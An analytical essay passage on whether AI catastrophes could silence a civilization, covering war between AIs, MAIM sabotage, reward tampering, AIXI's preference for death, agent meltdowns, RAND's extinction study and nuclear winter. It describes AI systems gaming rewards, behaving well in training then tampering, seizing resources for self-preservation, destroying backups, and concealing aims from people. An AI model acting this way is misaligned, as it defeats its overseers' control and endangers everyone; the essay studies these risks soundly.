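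When striking first gives a large enough advantage, any peaceful split leaves at least one side better off attacking. If whichever AI attacks first has a 90 percent chance of winning, and the war would destroy 20 percent of what they are fighting over, each needs at least 72 percent of the total to accept peace, and they cannot both have that much. Fearon doubted that states often face this situation. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly exaggerated the advantage of attacking, they did not conclude that war was inevitable whatever the diplomats agreed. He thought the advantage mattered mainly because it left fewer acceptable deals, which made it easier for bluffing and mistrust to cause war.

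Fear can lead to much more destructive wars than greed. If a war would destroy 90 percent of everything and the first to strike has a 90 percent chance of winning, an AI can expect 0.09 of the total if it attacks, 0.01 if it is attacked, and 0.5 if there is peace. It should strike first if it thinks the chance that its rival is about to attack is above about 84 percent. If the war would destroy only half of everything, the threshold falls to about 11 percent. A false alarm could therefore start a ruinous war between two AIs that both wanted peace. However, a frightened AI attacks because it hopes to keep something, so if both AIs knew that the war would destroy everything, neither would gain by attacking, however frightened it was.

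A war can also start because one side is growing stronger. Suppose that A and B are competing for resources worth 1 in total, and that a war would destroy 90 percent of them whenever it happened. B has an even chance of beating A today but will have only a 5 percent chance next year. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.05 to B. If B waits, A can safely offer it as little as 0.005 from then on, because that is all a war would then be worth to B. Unless B expects to do extremely well in the meantime, it should attack today. The destructiveness of war hardly deters B, because it reduces the value of fighting now and of fighting later by the same factor. Fearon notes that the declining side in such a case fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and need not expect to be attacked.

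Of all the deliberate wars in the model, this one worries me most, because AI could change relative strength far faster than states have usually experienced. A could prevent it by giving B enough computers or factories to keep up. Fearon thought rising states sometimes have a reason to give up the sources of their new strength in this way. But A might not notice the danger in time, or might not believe that B would attack.

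A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, thinks war between AIs is almost inevitable. If even one AI were built to hunt down the others, the others could never trust one another, so the safest course for each would be to strike first. The war might last only seconds, and people might notice only that an advanced AI system had mysteriously stopped working. But one rogue AI would not necessarily lead to a war of all against all, because the others could join forces against it and would lose allies by attacking one another. Even if A. Nobody is right about the war, he or she predicts that it would have "one winner", which would then turn on humanity. That winner is the sort of AI that ought to be visible from other stars.

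### How both sides could lose

Two AIs could still destroy each other by mistake. Each might expect a limited war and fail to see how much its own factories relied on the power grid it was bombing. They might also retaliate in steps that each seemed tolerable. If every round of attacks destroyed 20 percent of the remaining industry, only about 11 percent would be left after ten rounds.

*The polarity problem*, an essay about whether one powerful AI would be safer than several, warns that AIs might fight long wars that neither side could win, with humanity as a "civilian casualty". A long war would destroy the AIs too only if they lost machines faster than they could replace them. While they could still build, both would have good reason to hide spare factories from each other.

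Threats are another possible cause. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a case in which an AI that is indifferent to people threatens to release a virus that would kill everyone unless a rival AI that cares about people gives in. The rival might refuse, perhaps because giving in would invite more threats. If the first AI then released the virus, everyone would die, but both AIs would keep running, at least for as long as they could manage without human workers. Clifton and colleagues discuss a possible defence called a surrogate goal. Designers would make an AI respond to a threat of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against people. A blackmailer could then threaten to simulate clouds and get the same response, and nobody would be hurt if the AI refused and the threat were carried out.

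Well-intentioned AIs could also go to war. One AI might care only about human beings and another about every living thing on Earth, and each might regard the other's plans as monstrous. Turchin and Denkenberger compare such AIs to the Christian countries that fought one another during the Reformation. Both AIs would still want to spare people, which should make them fight more carefully.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that the conditions for war are necessary but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If two planets had the same rivalry between the same AIs, war might therefore break out on only one of them.

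### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Governments might go to war over AI before any AI could start a war itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Sabotage would start with covert interference and cyberattacks. If those failed, it could escalate to physical attacks on data centres and eventually to wider hostilities. The hope is that states would foresee this and hold back from the most dangerous projects.

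The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would strike before its rival's AI was finished. The logic is much like B's in the earlier example, except that the declining side need only destroy some data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible for now, because data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

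Critics doubt that such deterrence would work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to observe one another's progress reliably. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis adds that there is no clear line to watch for. Hendrycks and his co-authors would draw the line at AI research that runs without people, but AI takes over research gradually, so a state could keep advancing without ever obviously crossing it.

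Abecassis also thinks sabotage would only delay a project, because its developers could go back to an earlier saved version of their model. Even Stuxnet, a famously successful computer worm, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players sabotaged each other's projects and both sides carried on more slowly. A delay would hardly deter a state that believed the winner would rule the world, so its rivals would have to threaten something worse than sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

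Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also note that vague threats have deterred attacks on the American power grid, and hope that the threat of sabotage would push states towards inspections. Their reply reasonably answers the objection that MAIM creates the danger, but not the objection that it would fail to contain it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a similar arrangement and describes its stability as very uncertain.

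A state in the lead could try to reassure the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could credibly promise not to abuse a decisive advantage from AI over its adversaries. It finds this very hard if they are confident that the United States would both gain the advantage and abuse it, and easier if they are only worried. The race could also make existing disputes more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

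Civilization would survive a successful sabotage attack with less AI than before, and could try to rebuild it later. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could produce a catastrophe without a successor only if the attacks escalated to nuclear war or something equally destructive, most plausibly while AI still depended on people.

### One survivor is enough

For a war to leave no successor, it has to destroy every group of machines that could sustain itself, including those of AIs that stayed out of the fighting. Suppose the war has a 90 percent chance of destroying any one self-sufficient cluster of mines, power plants and factories, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all *n* of them is

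0.9^*n*.

If each of an AI's clusters independently had a 90 percent chance of being destroyed in a war, the chance of losing all of them would be 90 percent for a single cluster, 35 percent for ten and about half of one percent for fifty. The risks would not really be independent, since a weapon that destroyed one cluster might well destroy others of the same design. Still, an AI that expected a war would vary the designs of its clusters and keep them far apart.

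According to A. Nobody, an AI is hard to erase partly because of hidden and dormant copies, but a copy on a disk in a bunker would be useless if the war had left neither industry nor people to run it. An AI that kept even a small working industry could recover. If the war destroyed 90 percent of its machines and the rest doubled in number every five years, it would have as many as before in about 17 years.

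AIs are therefore most likely to destroy one another early on, when they have few or no self-sufficient clusters, but people might survive such a war and rebuild. Later, some machines might be out of reach on the Moon or asteroids. A single factory there that could make all its own parts would be enough for AI to survive, even if the war left nothing alive or running on Earth.

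## AI that breaks down and takes its civilization with it

An AI that crashed would normally do little harm, because its makers would restart it or restore an earlier version. A crash could help end a civilization if the AI did enormous damage before it failed, or if people relied on it so heavily that they could not survive without it. For the catastrophe to leave no AI successor, any machines still running would also have to stop.

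Turchin and Denkenberger describe many ways an AI that had taken over the world might later halt, but they think this is unlikely. They expect the risk from AI to peak after the first self-improving AI appears and before one or more AIs gain global power. They hope a superhuman AI would then recover from most of its bugs, much as a computer restarts in safe mode. Some of the same faults could occur in earlier AIs that are worse at repairing themselves.

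### Faults in self-improvement

An AI that rewrites its own code can introduce a new bug each time. In the most drastic kind of rewrite, it produces a new version, tests it, then shuts itself down and starts the replacement. It may lose control of its surroundings during the switch. Testing also gets harder as the program grows, because the number of possible internal states grows much faster than the program's size. An AI with rivals would probably take more risks to keep up.

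Suppose that each rewrite has a chance *e* of introducing a fatal fault. The chance of surviving *n* rewrites is then

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

If each rewrite had a 0.1 percent chance (*e*) of destroying the AI, the AI would have a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. But the risk might fall as the AI improved. If the risk started at 1 percent and halved with every new version, the AI would have about a 98 percent chance of surviving any number of rewrites. Self-improvement is therefore most dangerous to an AI whose ability to check its own work lags behind its other abilities.

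Eurisko, an early program that could change its own rules, had faults of this kind. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, one rule copied itself and stopped the program, and another interfered with the program's internal measure of success. Nobody was hurt, because nothing important depended on Eurisko. Turchin and Denkenberger also imagine a decaying atom flipping one bit in the description of an AI's goal. This seems less serious, since ordinary servers already detect and correct most such errors.

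### Tampering with the reward

Developers train many AIs by reinforcement learning, in which a program gives the AI a numerical reward and training adjusts the AI to earn more of it. An AI that understood this might seize control of the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares it to a bear that learned tricks for fish as a cub and, once grown, takes the fish without doing the tricks.

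Turchin and Denkenberger think such an AI might lose interest in the outside world, like a drug addict. A power grid under its control would then be at risk of failing. But they also suggest that the AI might keep building larger memory banks to hold a larger number, which would be a form of expansion.

An AI that planned ahead would be unlikely to halt, because it would have the usual reasons to protect itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that it might take control of much of the economy to secure its supply of electricity and spare parts. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) mentions a similar worry, that a highly intelligent agent would adopt a trivial goal and "thereafter only strive for survival".

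Only a very short-sighted AI would let its power supply fail. If it valued each day's reward at 90 percent of the previous day's, a reward a year away would be worth practically nothing to it. Its makers might notice this short-sightedness before they trusted it with anything important, because it would be bad at any job that needed planning. However, an AI might behave well throughout its training and tamper with its reward only when it first got the chance.

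### Finished tasks and goals that stop making sense

An AI might also stop because it had nothing left to do. In *A Map*, a 2015 post, Turchin describes this idea, which a Russian-language blogger called hitthelimit suggested as a possible explanation for the Fermi paradox. The blogger's idea is that an AI that keeps improving itself becomes able to achieve any goal in a finite time, and then stops. Turchin objects that many goals have no natural end, and he does not think the idea fully explains the paradox. An AI with an endless goal might still arrange for the goal to be met after it stopped, but Turchin notes that this would not endanger anyone if the goal was good.

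The task would have to be deadly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of an AI that eliminates deadly disease by killing all living things. Such an AI could then switch itself off, unless its goal also required it to stop life from returning.

Turchin and Denkenberger connect these cases with the halting problem in computer science. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. This makes it hard to rule out a halt in a complicated AI, but it is not evidence that a halt is likely.

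Contradictory goals are another suggested cause. An AI told to keep everyone safe and never to restrict anyone's freedom could not fully do both. A program that required a logically perfect plan might get stuck, but people often have conflicting goals and compromise between them. An AI capable enough to run a civilization would almost certainly have had to learn to do the same.

A goal can also lose its meaning when the AI learns more about the world, a problem known as an ontological crisis. Suppose that an AI has to preserve every species, and then discovers that living things do not divide neatly into species. It might adopt a reasonable substitute goal, adopt a terrible one, or stop working. A change of beliefs could also lead an AI to kill people while it keeps running. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of an AI that comes to believe in an afterlife and kills everyone to send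 them to paradise.

Turchin and Denkenberger also suggest that an AI might halt after concluding that its goals are arbitrary, because no fact about the world proves that it ought to do anything. In *A Map*, Turchin argues that pain, instinct and emotion protect people from this conclusion, but an AI able to edit its goals could simplify them to nothing.

An AI that judges possible changes to itself by its present goal will usually reject any that would make it stop pursuing that goal, which is a standard reason to doubt that an AI would break itself. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), this argument requires that the AI evaluates the future by its current goal, that it can predict how a change would affect its later behaviour, and that the goal does not favour the change. Some common designs fail one of these conditions, so the protection is incomplete. But an AI that failed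 to foresee the effects of changing itself would probably also struggle to carry out long plans in the outside world.

### When an ideal agent prefers its own end

An AI could also stop because stopping was the best option by its own standards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows when this would happen for AIXI and a related agent. AIXI is a mathematical ideal that can learn to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. It can't be built because no real computer could do its calculations.

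The researchers define death as the point after which the agent makes no more observations and takes no more actions. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and the researchers interpret the shortfall as its chance of dying, so a total of 0.9 means a 10 percent chance of death at that step. They proved that an agent trying to maximize its reward treats death exactly like a state it can never leave, in which every reward is zero.

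Whether zero is good or bad depends on what the agent would get by staying alive. For an agent that knows how its environment works, they proved two results:

- If rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that means certain immediate death, provided that some other action offers a positive reward.
- If rewards are always negative, it takes an action that means certain immediate death whenever one is available.

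Suppose that engineers reward an AI for running a power grid on a scale from 0 to 1, and it averages 0.7. Shutting down permanently is worth 0, so the AI prefers to stay on. The engineers then turn the rewards into penalties by subtracting 1 from each. The AI now averages −0.3 by staying on, so it would prefer to shut down permanently, which is still worth 0. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged because all its options get worse equally, but here the value of shutting down stays the same.

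Designers could avoid this by giving death its own, sufficiently low value. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might instead use the preference as a safeguard, since an AI that wanted to die could destroy itself once it was clever enough to find a way, before it became superintelligent. They acknowledge that a suicidal AI would be dangerous and would need a fairly safe way to end itself.

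The mathematical model treats death as permanent, but real engineers would restart a valuable AI if they had backups. An AI that expected every future reward to be negative, and that counted its restarted copies' rewards as its own, would have a reason to destroy the backups, the computers and perhaps the people able to rebuild them, and to leave nothing running. This is one of the few proposed causes that would directly link the AI's end to its makers' end, but it requires an AI with strange rewards and great destructive power, and makers who failed to notice either.

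Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI can become overconfident by surviving. It never observes its own death, so each danger it survives makes a safe world seem more likely to it. For the actions it actually takes, its estimate of the chance of dying eventually falls to zero, whatever the real risk. An AI that had survived a hundred risky rewrites might conclude that rewrites were safe. A practical AI could correct this by studying what happened to other copies of itself.

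### Relying on one AI for everything

Turchin and Denkenberger warn that if an AI that controlled the world halted, everything it controlled would stop too, possibly including vital infrastructure, implants in people's brains and defences against other AIs. The AI could cause a catastrophe this way without attacking anybody or even being very clever, as long as it was in charge of things that people could not do for themselves.

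Power, food and transport depend on one another. Lorries need fuel, fuel pumps need electricity, and power stations need deliveries. But many separate organisations run them, so a fault in one company's software rarely stops everything. If each of the three had an independent 1 percent chance per year of failing completely, all three would fail in the same year about once in a million years. If one AI ran all of them and had a 1 percent chance per year of halting, they would fail together about once a century. Using several AIs would reduce this risk much less if they were copies of one model with the same hidden bug.

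People could take over from a failed AI if they still knew how to run its systems. After a few generations of automation, there might be no trained operators or manual switches, and many people could starve to death while the population learned. The survivors might be able to rebuild, since the breakdown would leave mines, tools and books intact, which a nuclear war might not.

People would become completely dependent on AI only after machines had taken over most physical work, and by then the machines might be able to maintain themselves and outlast humanity. Turchin and Denkenberger note that robots could go on working after the central AI halted, and might even evolve into a kind of grey goo. To leave no successor, the halt would have to stop every robot that could keep an industry going. That is most plausible if the robots take all their instructions from one centre. A single bug would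 be less likely to stop a less centralized system, though Turchin and Denkenberger think such a system would be more prone to war between AIs.

### Shrinking populations and their machines

A civilization might also die out gradually while its machines kept everyone comfortable. *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) proposes falling birth rates as a Great Filter. The world's fertility rate fell from 5.3 children per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, and Dougan expects the rate to settle near 1.35 in the 2200s.

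At a fertility rate of 1.35 children per woman, each generation would be about 64 percent as large as the one before, since replacement requires about 2.1. The population would fall to a tenth of its size roughly every 150 years. Dougan's model gives 10 million people around 2550 and 10,000 around the year 3000. If fertility settled at 0.6, the figure Dougan gives for Korea today, the population would reach 10,000 around 2434.

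Dougan thinks other intelligent species would follow the same course. They would have few natural predators, medicine that kept their young alive, contraception, and enjoyable alternatives to raising children. A shrinking society would normally get poorer, which might lead people to have more children again. Dougan expects machines to keep living standards stable, so AI would remove this possible check on population decline.

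The forecast depends on fertility staying low for centuries in every group. Suppose that 1 percent of people belonged to communities that doubled in size each generation, while everyone else followed Dougan's forecast. The two groups would be about equal after four generations, and the total population would soon start to grow. This assumes that children keep their parents' habits, which they often do not. Dougan points out that no advanced economy has ever reversed a falling fertility trend, but a few exceptions would be enough to prevent extinction.

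Dougan's claim that unconscious machines would stop when the last person died is harder to accept. A thermostat will keep heating an empty house until the fuel runs out, and a machine that could fetch its own fuel would keep running longer.

If the population shrinks slowly, the machines are more likely to be able to maintain and copy themselves. Once only 10,000 people were left, they could live well only if machines ran the mines, power stations and chip plants and repaired one another, which is very close to self-sufficient AI. People would also have had centuries to order a probe built. For Dougan's scenario to leave no successor, something would have to make the machines stop, such as a rule that they must regularly get a person's approval to continue. A cautious society might well adopt such a rule, but it would have to cover every machine that could expand.

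Dougan also treats the lack of any sign of alien civilizations as evidence that machines do not become conscious, arguing that conscious machines would have colonized the universe. But we would also see no sign of civilizations if hardly any had ever existed, so the lack of signs is very weak evidence about machine consciousness.

### The Raiden–Turchin exchange

In *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Raiden (2016) suggested that a powerful but unstable AI might destroy itself along with its makers. Its goal might contradict itself, or change whenever the AI examined it. Most such AIs would crash or do nothing useful. But developers would keep trying to fix them, and before they built a stable one, they might build one that could improve itself a great deal while remaining unstable. Raiden compared such an AI to humans, who have gained a lot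 of power through general reasoning despite serious flaws.

Turchin replied that an unstable AI might still launch simple von Neumann probes before it crashed. These machines travel to other stars and build copies of themselves there. If the probes could not change their own design, a philosophical crisis would not affect them. Among many failed AIs, at least one would surely have launched some.

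Raiden gave three answers. Most AIs might never build simple probes, because they would expect to lead the expansion themselves. An increasingly unstable AI might get hold of nuclear weapons or destructive nanotechnology and destroy itself long before it could build a probe. Finally, any probe capable of colonizing the universe might need to be so intelligent that it would risk the same breakdown.

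The second answer is the most convincing, because nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 and nobody is close to building a self-copying starship. The first answer helps only if the AI fails before it sets out. The third is doubtful, because bacteria copy themselves without reflection. Building a copy from unfamiliar rocks is much harder than what bacteria do, though. The probes would not need to be very reliable either. If 40 percent failed before making any copies and the rest made two each before failing, every 100 probes would leave 120, so their numbers would still grow.

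Turchin then asked about a case with 100,000 AIs, and thought it implausible that all of them would fall into the same trap before building a probe. Raiden would not have been too surprised if none had succeeded, partly because a probe would have to get out of the AI's "crash radius" in time. If the AIs failed independently, there would be at least even odds of no successes only if each had at most about a 7 in a million chance of launching a working probe. Raiden suggested that different unstable AIs might converge on similar behaviour, which would make their failures less independent.

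Turchin also doubted that all the makers would die. Many might survive, and some would already have enhanced themselves with advanced technology. A single surviving group could settle space without AI. Raiden first thought he meant that the AI would create stable minds, and answered that an insane AI probably could not. Turchin explained that the survivors would be the original people, and Raiden did not reply. This is the most serious gap in Raiden's proposal, because an AI's instability explains why it would fail but not why it would kill everybody first.

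Turchin also suggested that an AI might leave behind tiny machines that could copy themselves in space but could not travel between stars on purpose. They might still drift from comet to comet and fill the galaxy in about a billion years. Another reader, Coacher, objected that the proposal works only if AIs almost always both kill their makers and fail to spread. That objection concerns whether AIs on different worlds would consistently share a flaw, rather than how one AI fails.

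### How AI agents fail over long runs

Today's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, sometimes break down in ways that resemble Raiden's unstable AI. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reviews results from Vending-Bench, a simulated test of running a vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop, from which it rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear connection to the model's working memory filling up. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes such a "meltdown" as a shift from coherent mistakes to repetition, self-contradiction and invented results.

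Agents also do not reliably stop when something goes wrong. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) found unsafe or harmful behaviour in about 65 percent of runs in which an agent encountered an ordinary error, such as a missing file.

Whole groups of agents can fail too. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated societies that ran for 15 days with the same roles and rules but different models. The outcomes ranged from stable government to the loss of the entire population. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the society run by Grok committed about 180 crimes and died out within four days, while Claude's was the safest. Verdict reports that the company behind the study also described one agent as the first on record to choose to end itself. The study shows that the choice of model can determine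 whether a simulated society survives, but it is weak evidence about an AI running a real economy, because the agents were characters in a simulation whose rules allowed them to die.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail consistently, as if pursuing a wrong goal, or erratically. They gave models the same tasks many times and divided the errors into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changed from one attempt to the next:

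error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues used "error-incoherence" to mean the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were generally more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

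The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that this measure does not show how often a model fails. A model that made one random mistake in a million answers would score as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would score as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The experiments therefore give some support to the idea that AI can fail erratically, but not to the idea that it becomes less stable as it becomes more powerful.

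Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several attempts reduced the variance, as expected. An AI usually cannot undo a real-world action and try again, but people could require several different AIs to agree before any irreversible action. This would make it much harder to destroy a civilization by accident.

### Dangerous for a week, unreliable for a decade

An AI could be competent enough to end a civilization but too unstable to leave anything behind, because destruction can take much less time than expansion. Suppose an AI has a 50 percent chance of breaking down permanently each year. It has about a 99 percent chance of lasting a week, which might be long enough to start a nuclear war. Its chance of lasting ten years is less than one in a thousand, and building an industry able to leave the planet could take far longer.

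The instability that makes an AI break down also makes a complete catastrophe less likely. Killing nearly everyone is difficult, and an AI that had begun to contradict itself would probably do it less thoroughly than one that could follow a plan. Survivors might then restart the AI or manage without it. An unstable AI is most dangerous if it controls something that could do most of the damage in one brief failure, such as nuclear weapons. People can reduce that danger by keeping the AI away from such weapons, even if they never learn to make it stable.

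## Whether the destruction would be permanent

A civilization that collapsed and then rebuilt its industry would get another chance to spread through space. An AI catastrophe can therefore keep a planet silent only if nobody there ever recovers, or if every recovery ends in another disaster.

### What a second chance is worth

Suppose that a fraction *p* of technological eras end in catastrophe and the rest lead to expansion. After a fraction *r* of the catastrophes, somebody on the planet gets back to the same stage and faces the same odds again. Let *x* be the chance that the planet eventually produces an expansion. It can do so at the first attempt, with a chance of 1 − *p*, or it can suffer a catastrophe, recover and be back where it started:

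*x* = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *r* × *x*.

Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *pr*).

| Share of eras that end in catastrophe | Chance of expansion with no recovery | With recovery after 80% of catastrophes | With recovery after 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 36% | 92% |
| 99% | 1% | 4.8% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 9% |

If 90 percent of eras ended in catastrophe but 99 percent of catastrophes were followed by recovery, a planet would go through about nine eras on average and would probably expand in the end. Recovery can multiply the chance of expansion by at most 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the chance of recovering from a catastrophe. This limit is 5 when *r* is 0.8 and 100 when it is 0.99. To be as strong a filter as permanent collapses, temporary ones would therefore have to leave each era a much smaller chance of avoiding catastrophe.

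The formula assumes that the odds never change. Survivors who understood what had happened might be more careful next time, which would lower *p*. Their ancestors might also have burned the fuel that was easiest to extract, which would lower *r*. If AI destroyed every civilization, *r* would make no difference.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Extinction would rule out a human recovery. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study, examines whether AI could cause it. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American. Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving no survivors, with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes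 to the climate, but not whether it would want to.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone, even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The report considers pathogens more dangerous. A combination of them could probably be made almost 100 percent lethal, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

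Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. The researchers, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), accepted this as a true extinction threat but found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in it.

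According to Vermeer, none of these extinctions could happen by accident. An AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. It would need that last ability because some of the killing would have to happen after society began to collapse.

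That requirement is hard to reconcile with a catastrophe that leaves no successor. An AI that could keep working until it had found the last isolated village might well be able to continue afterwards, while one that failed along with the power stations would probably leave some people alive. Long-lived gases are a possible exception, since they would go on heating the planet after the AI had stopped, but the AI would first have to conceal an enormous chemical industry.

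In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, rejected RAND's conclusion. It objected that a very advanced AI would not have to choose from RAND's three methods, and that it could take control without killing many people. For example, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once in control, the AI could take as long as it needed to kill everyone else. One reader replied that critics should at least describe a method that RAND had missed. The Observatory's argument is reasonable as a warning about AI in general, but it describes an AI that survives, which belongs with the expanding successors.

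The RAND researchers also considered combinations of threats. A pathogen would not need to be more than 99 percent lethal if nuclear weapons then hit the places where people had survived. Even a viable population of survivors would be so vulnerable that the next natural disaster might wipe it out.

### Nuclear winter

Hunger could kill many more people than the explosions if burning cities sent enough soot into the stratosphere. Rain forms below that height, so the soot would stay there for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a 2022 estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

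The larger estimate assumes that 4,400 weapons put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Calories from the world's main crops then fall by about 90 percent within three or four years. Countries stop trading food but give people half of the edible crops that would have gone to livestock. About a billion people could still be alive at the end of the second year. Australia would do better than most countries because its wheat would keep growing.

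The main dispute is whether city fires would carry a great deal of soot to high altitude. Researchers largely agree that this would cool the whole planet, according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025). Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at American nuclear weapons laboratories have predicted much less. Ross thinks the laboratories' stake in a credible nuclear force has influenced their judgment. That may be true, but it isn't evidence of how high the smoke would rise.

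The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested, made no estimate of its own. Its committee found that researchers know little about how much fuel modern cities contain, how fire spreads through rubble, or how much soot would wash out as it rose. Some earlier studies had assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, whereas about half is more likely. The committee proposed 2,000 warheads as a baseline for a large war, less than half the number assumed in the estimate of 5 billion deaths. It did not examine radioactive fallout. A United Nations panel should report on the wider question in 2027.

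Later research on the effects of a nuclear winter often starts from the same quantities of soot, so it cannot settle the dispute. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses existing simulations with 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot to estimate deaths from skin cancer. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* uses 150 million tonnes to work out what people could eat, and acknowledges that this is one possible outcome among many. New food sources might save many people, but *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* notes that nobody has yet run pilot-scale field trials under a realistic range of nuclear winter conditions.

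### How deadly a pandemic could be

Disease rarely destroys a species. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that it contributed to only 3.7 percent of known extinctions between 1500 and 2008. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's people. The epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas killed perhaps 90 percent of the indigenous population but still left survivors across two continents.

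An engineered disease could differ from natural ones, and estimates of the danger vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite two researchers who considered extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk as high as 1 in 30 over the next century. Neither estimate is based on a record of similar events, because no such record exists.

Even a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave about 800,000 people, and one that killed 99.9999 percent would leave about 8,000. The survivors would tend to be the people hardest to infect, such as islanders, submarine crews and anyone with a rare immunity.

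Mirror bacteria might remove some of these protections. They would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and nobody has made any yet. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research toward creating them, because immune systems might not stop them and predators might not be able to eat them. They could infect people, animals and plants, and might spread through the environment. Even a community that had shut out every infected visitor could then lose its crops or catch the disease from the soil.

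### How few people could start again

Humanity could probably recover from a very small number of people. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, Hanson (2007) took the minimum to be 100 people living fairly close together, noting that groups of about seventy seem to have colonized Polynesia and the New World. Luisa Rodriguez put the minimum between 100 and 1,000. The interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) gives a figure as low as 300. A smaller group would suffer from inbreeding but would not necessarily die out. The world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

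Rodriguez examined three imaginary catastrophes and judged how likely each was to lead to extinction within about a generation:

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's judgment of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
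| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and a worse nuclear winter | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez thought extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

Much of this optimism comes from the number of separate groups. Suppose that 800,000 survivors lived in 800 groups of 1,000, and that each group independently had a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance of human extinction would be about 1 in 3,000. If they lived in 80 groups of 10,000 instead, each with the same 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance of human extinction would be 45 percent. But Rodriguez thought that 90 percent was the most anyone should assume for groups of that size, and at 90 percent the chance of human extinction would be about 1 in 5,000.

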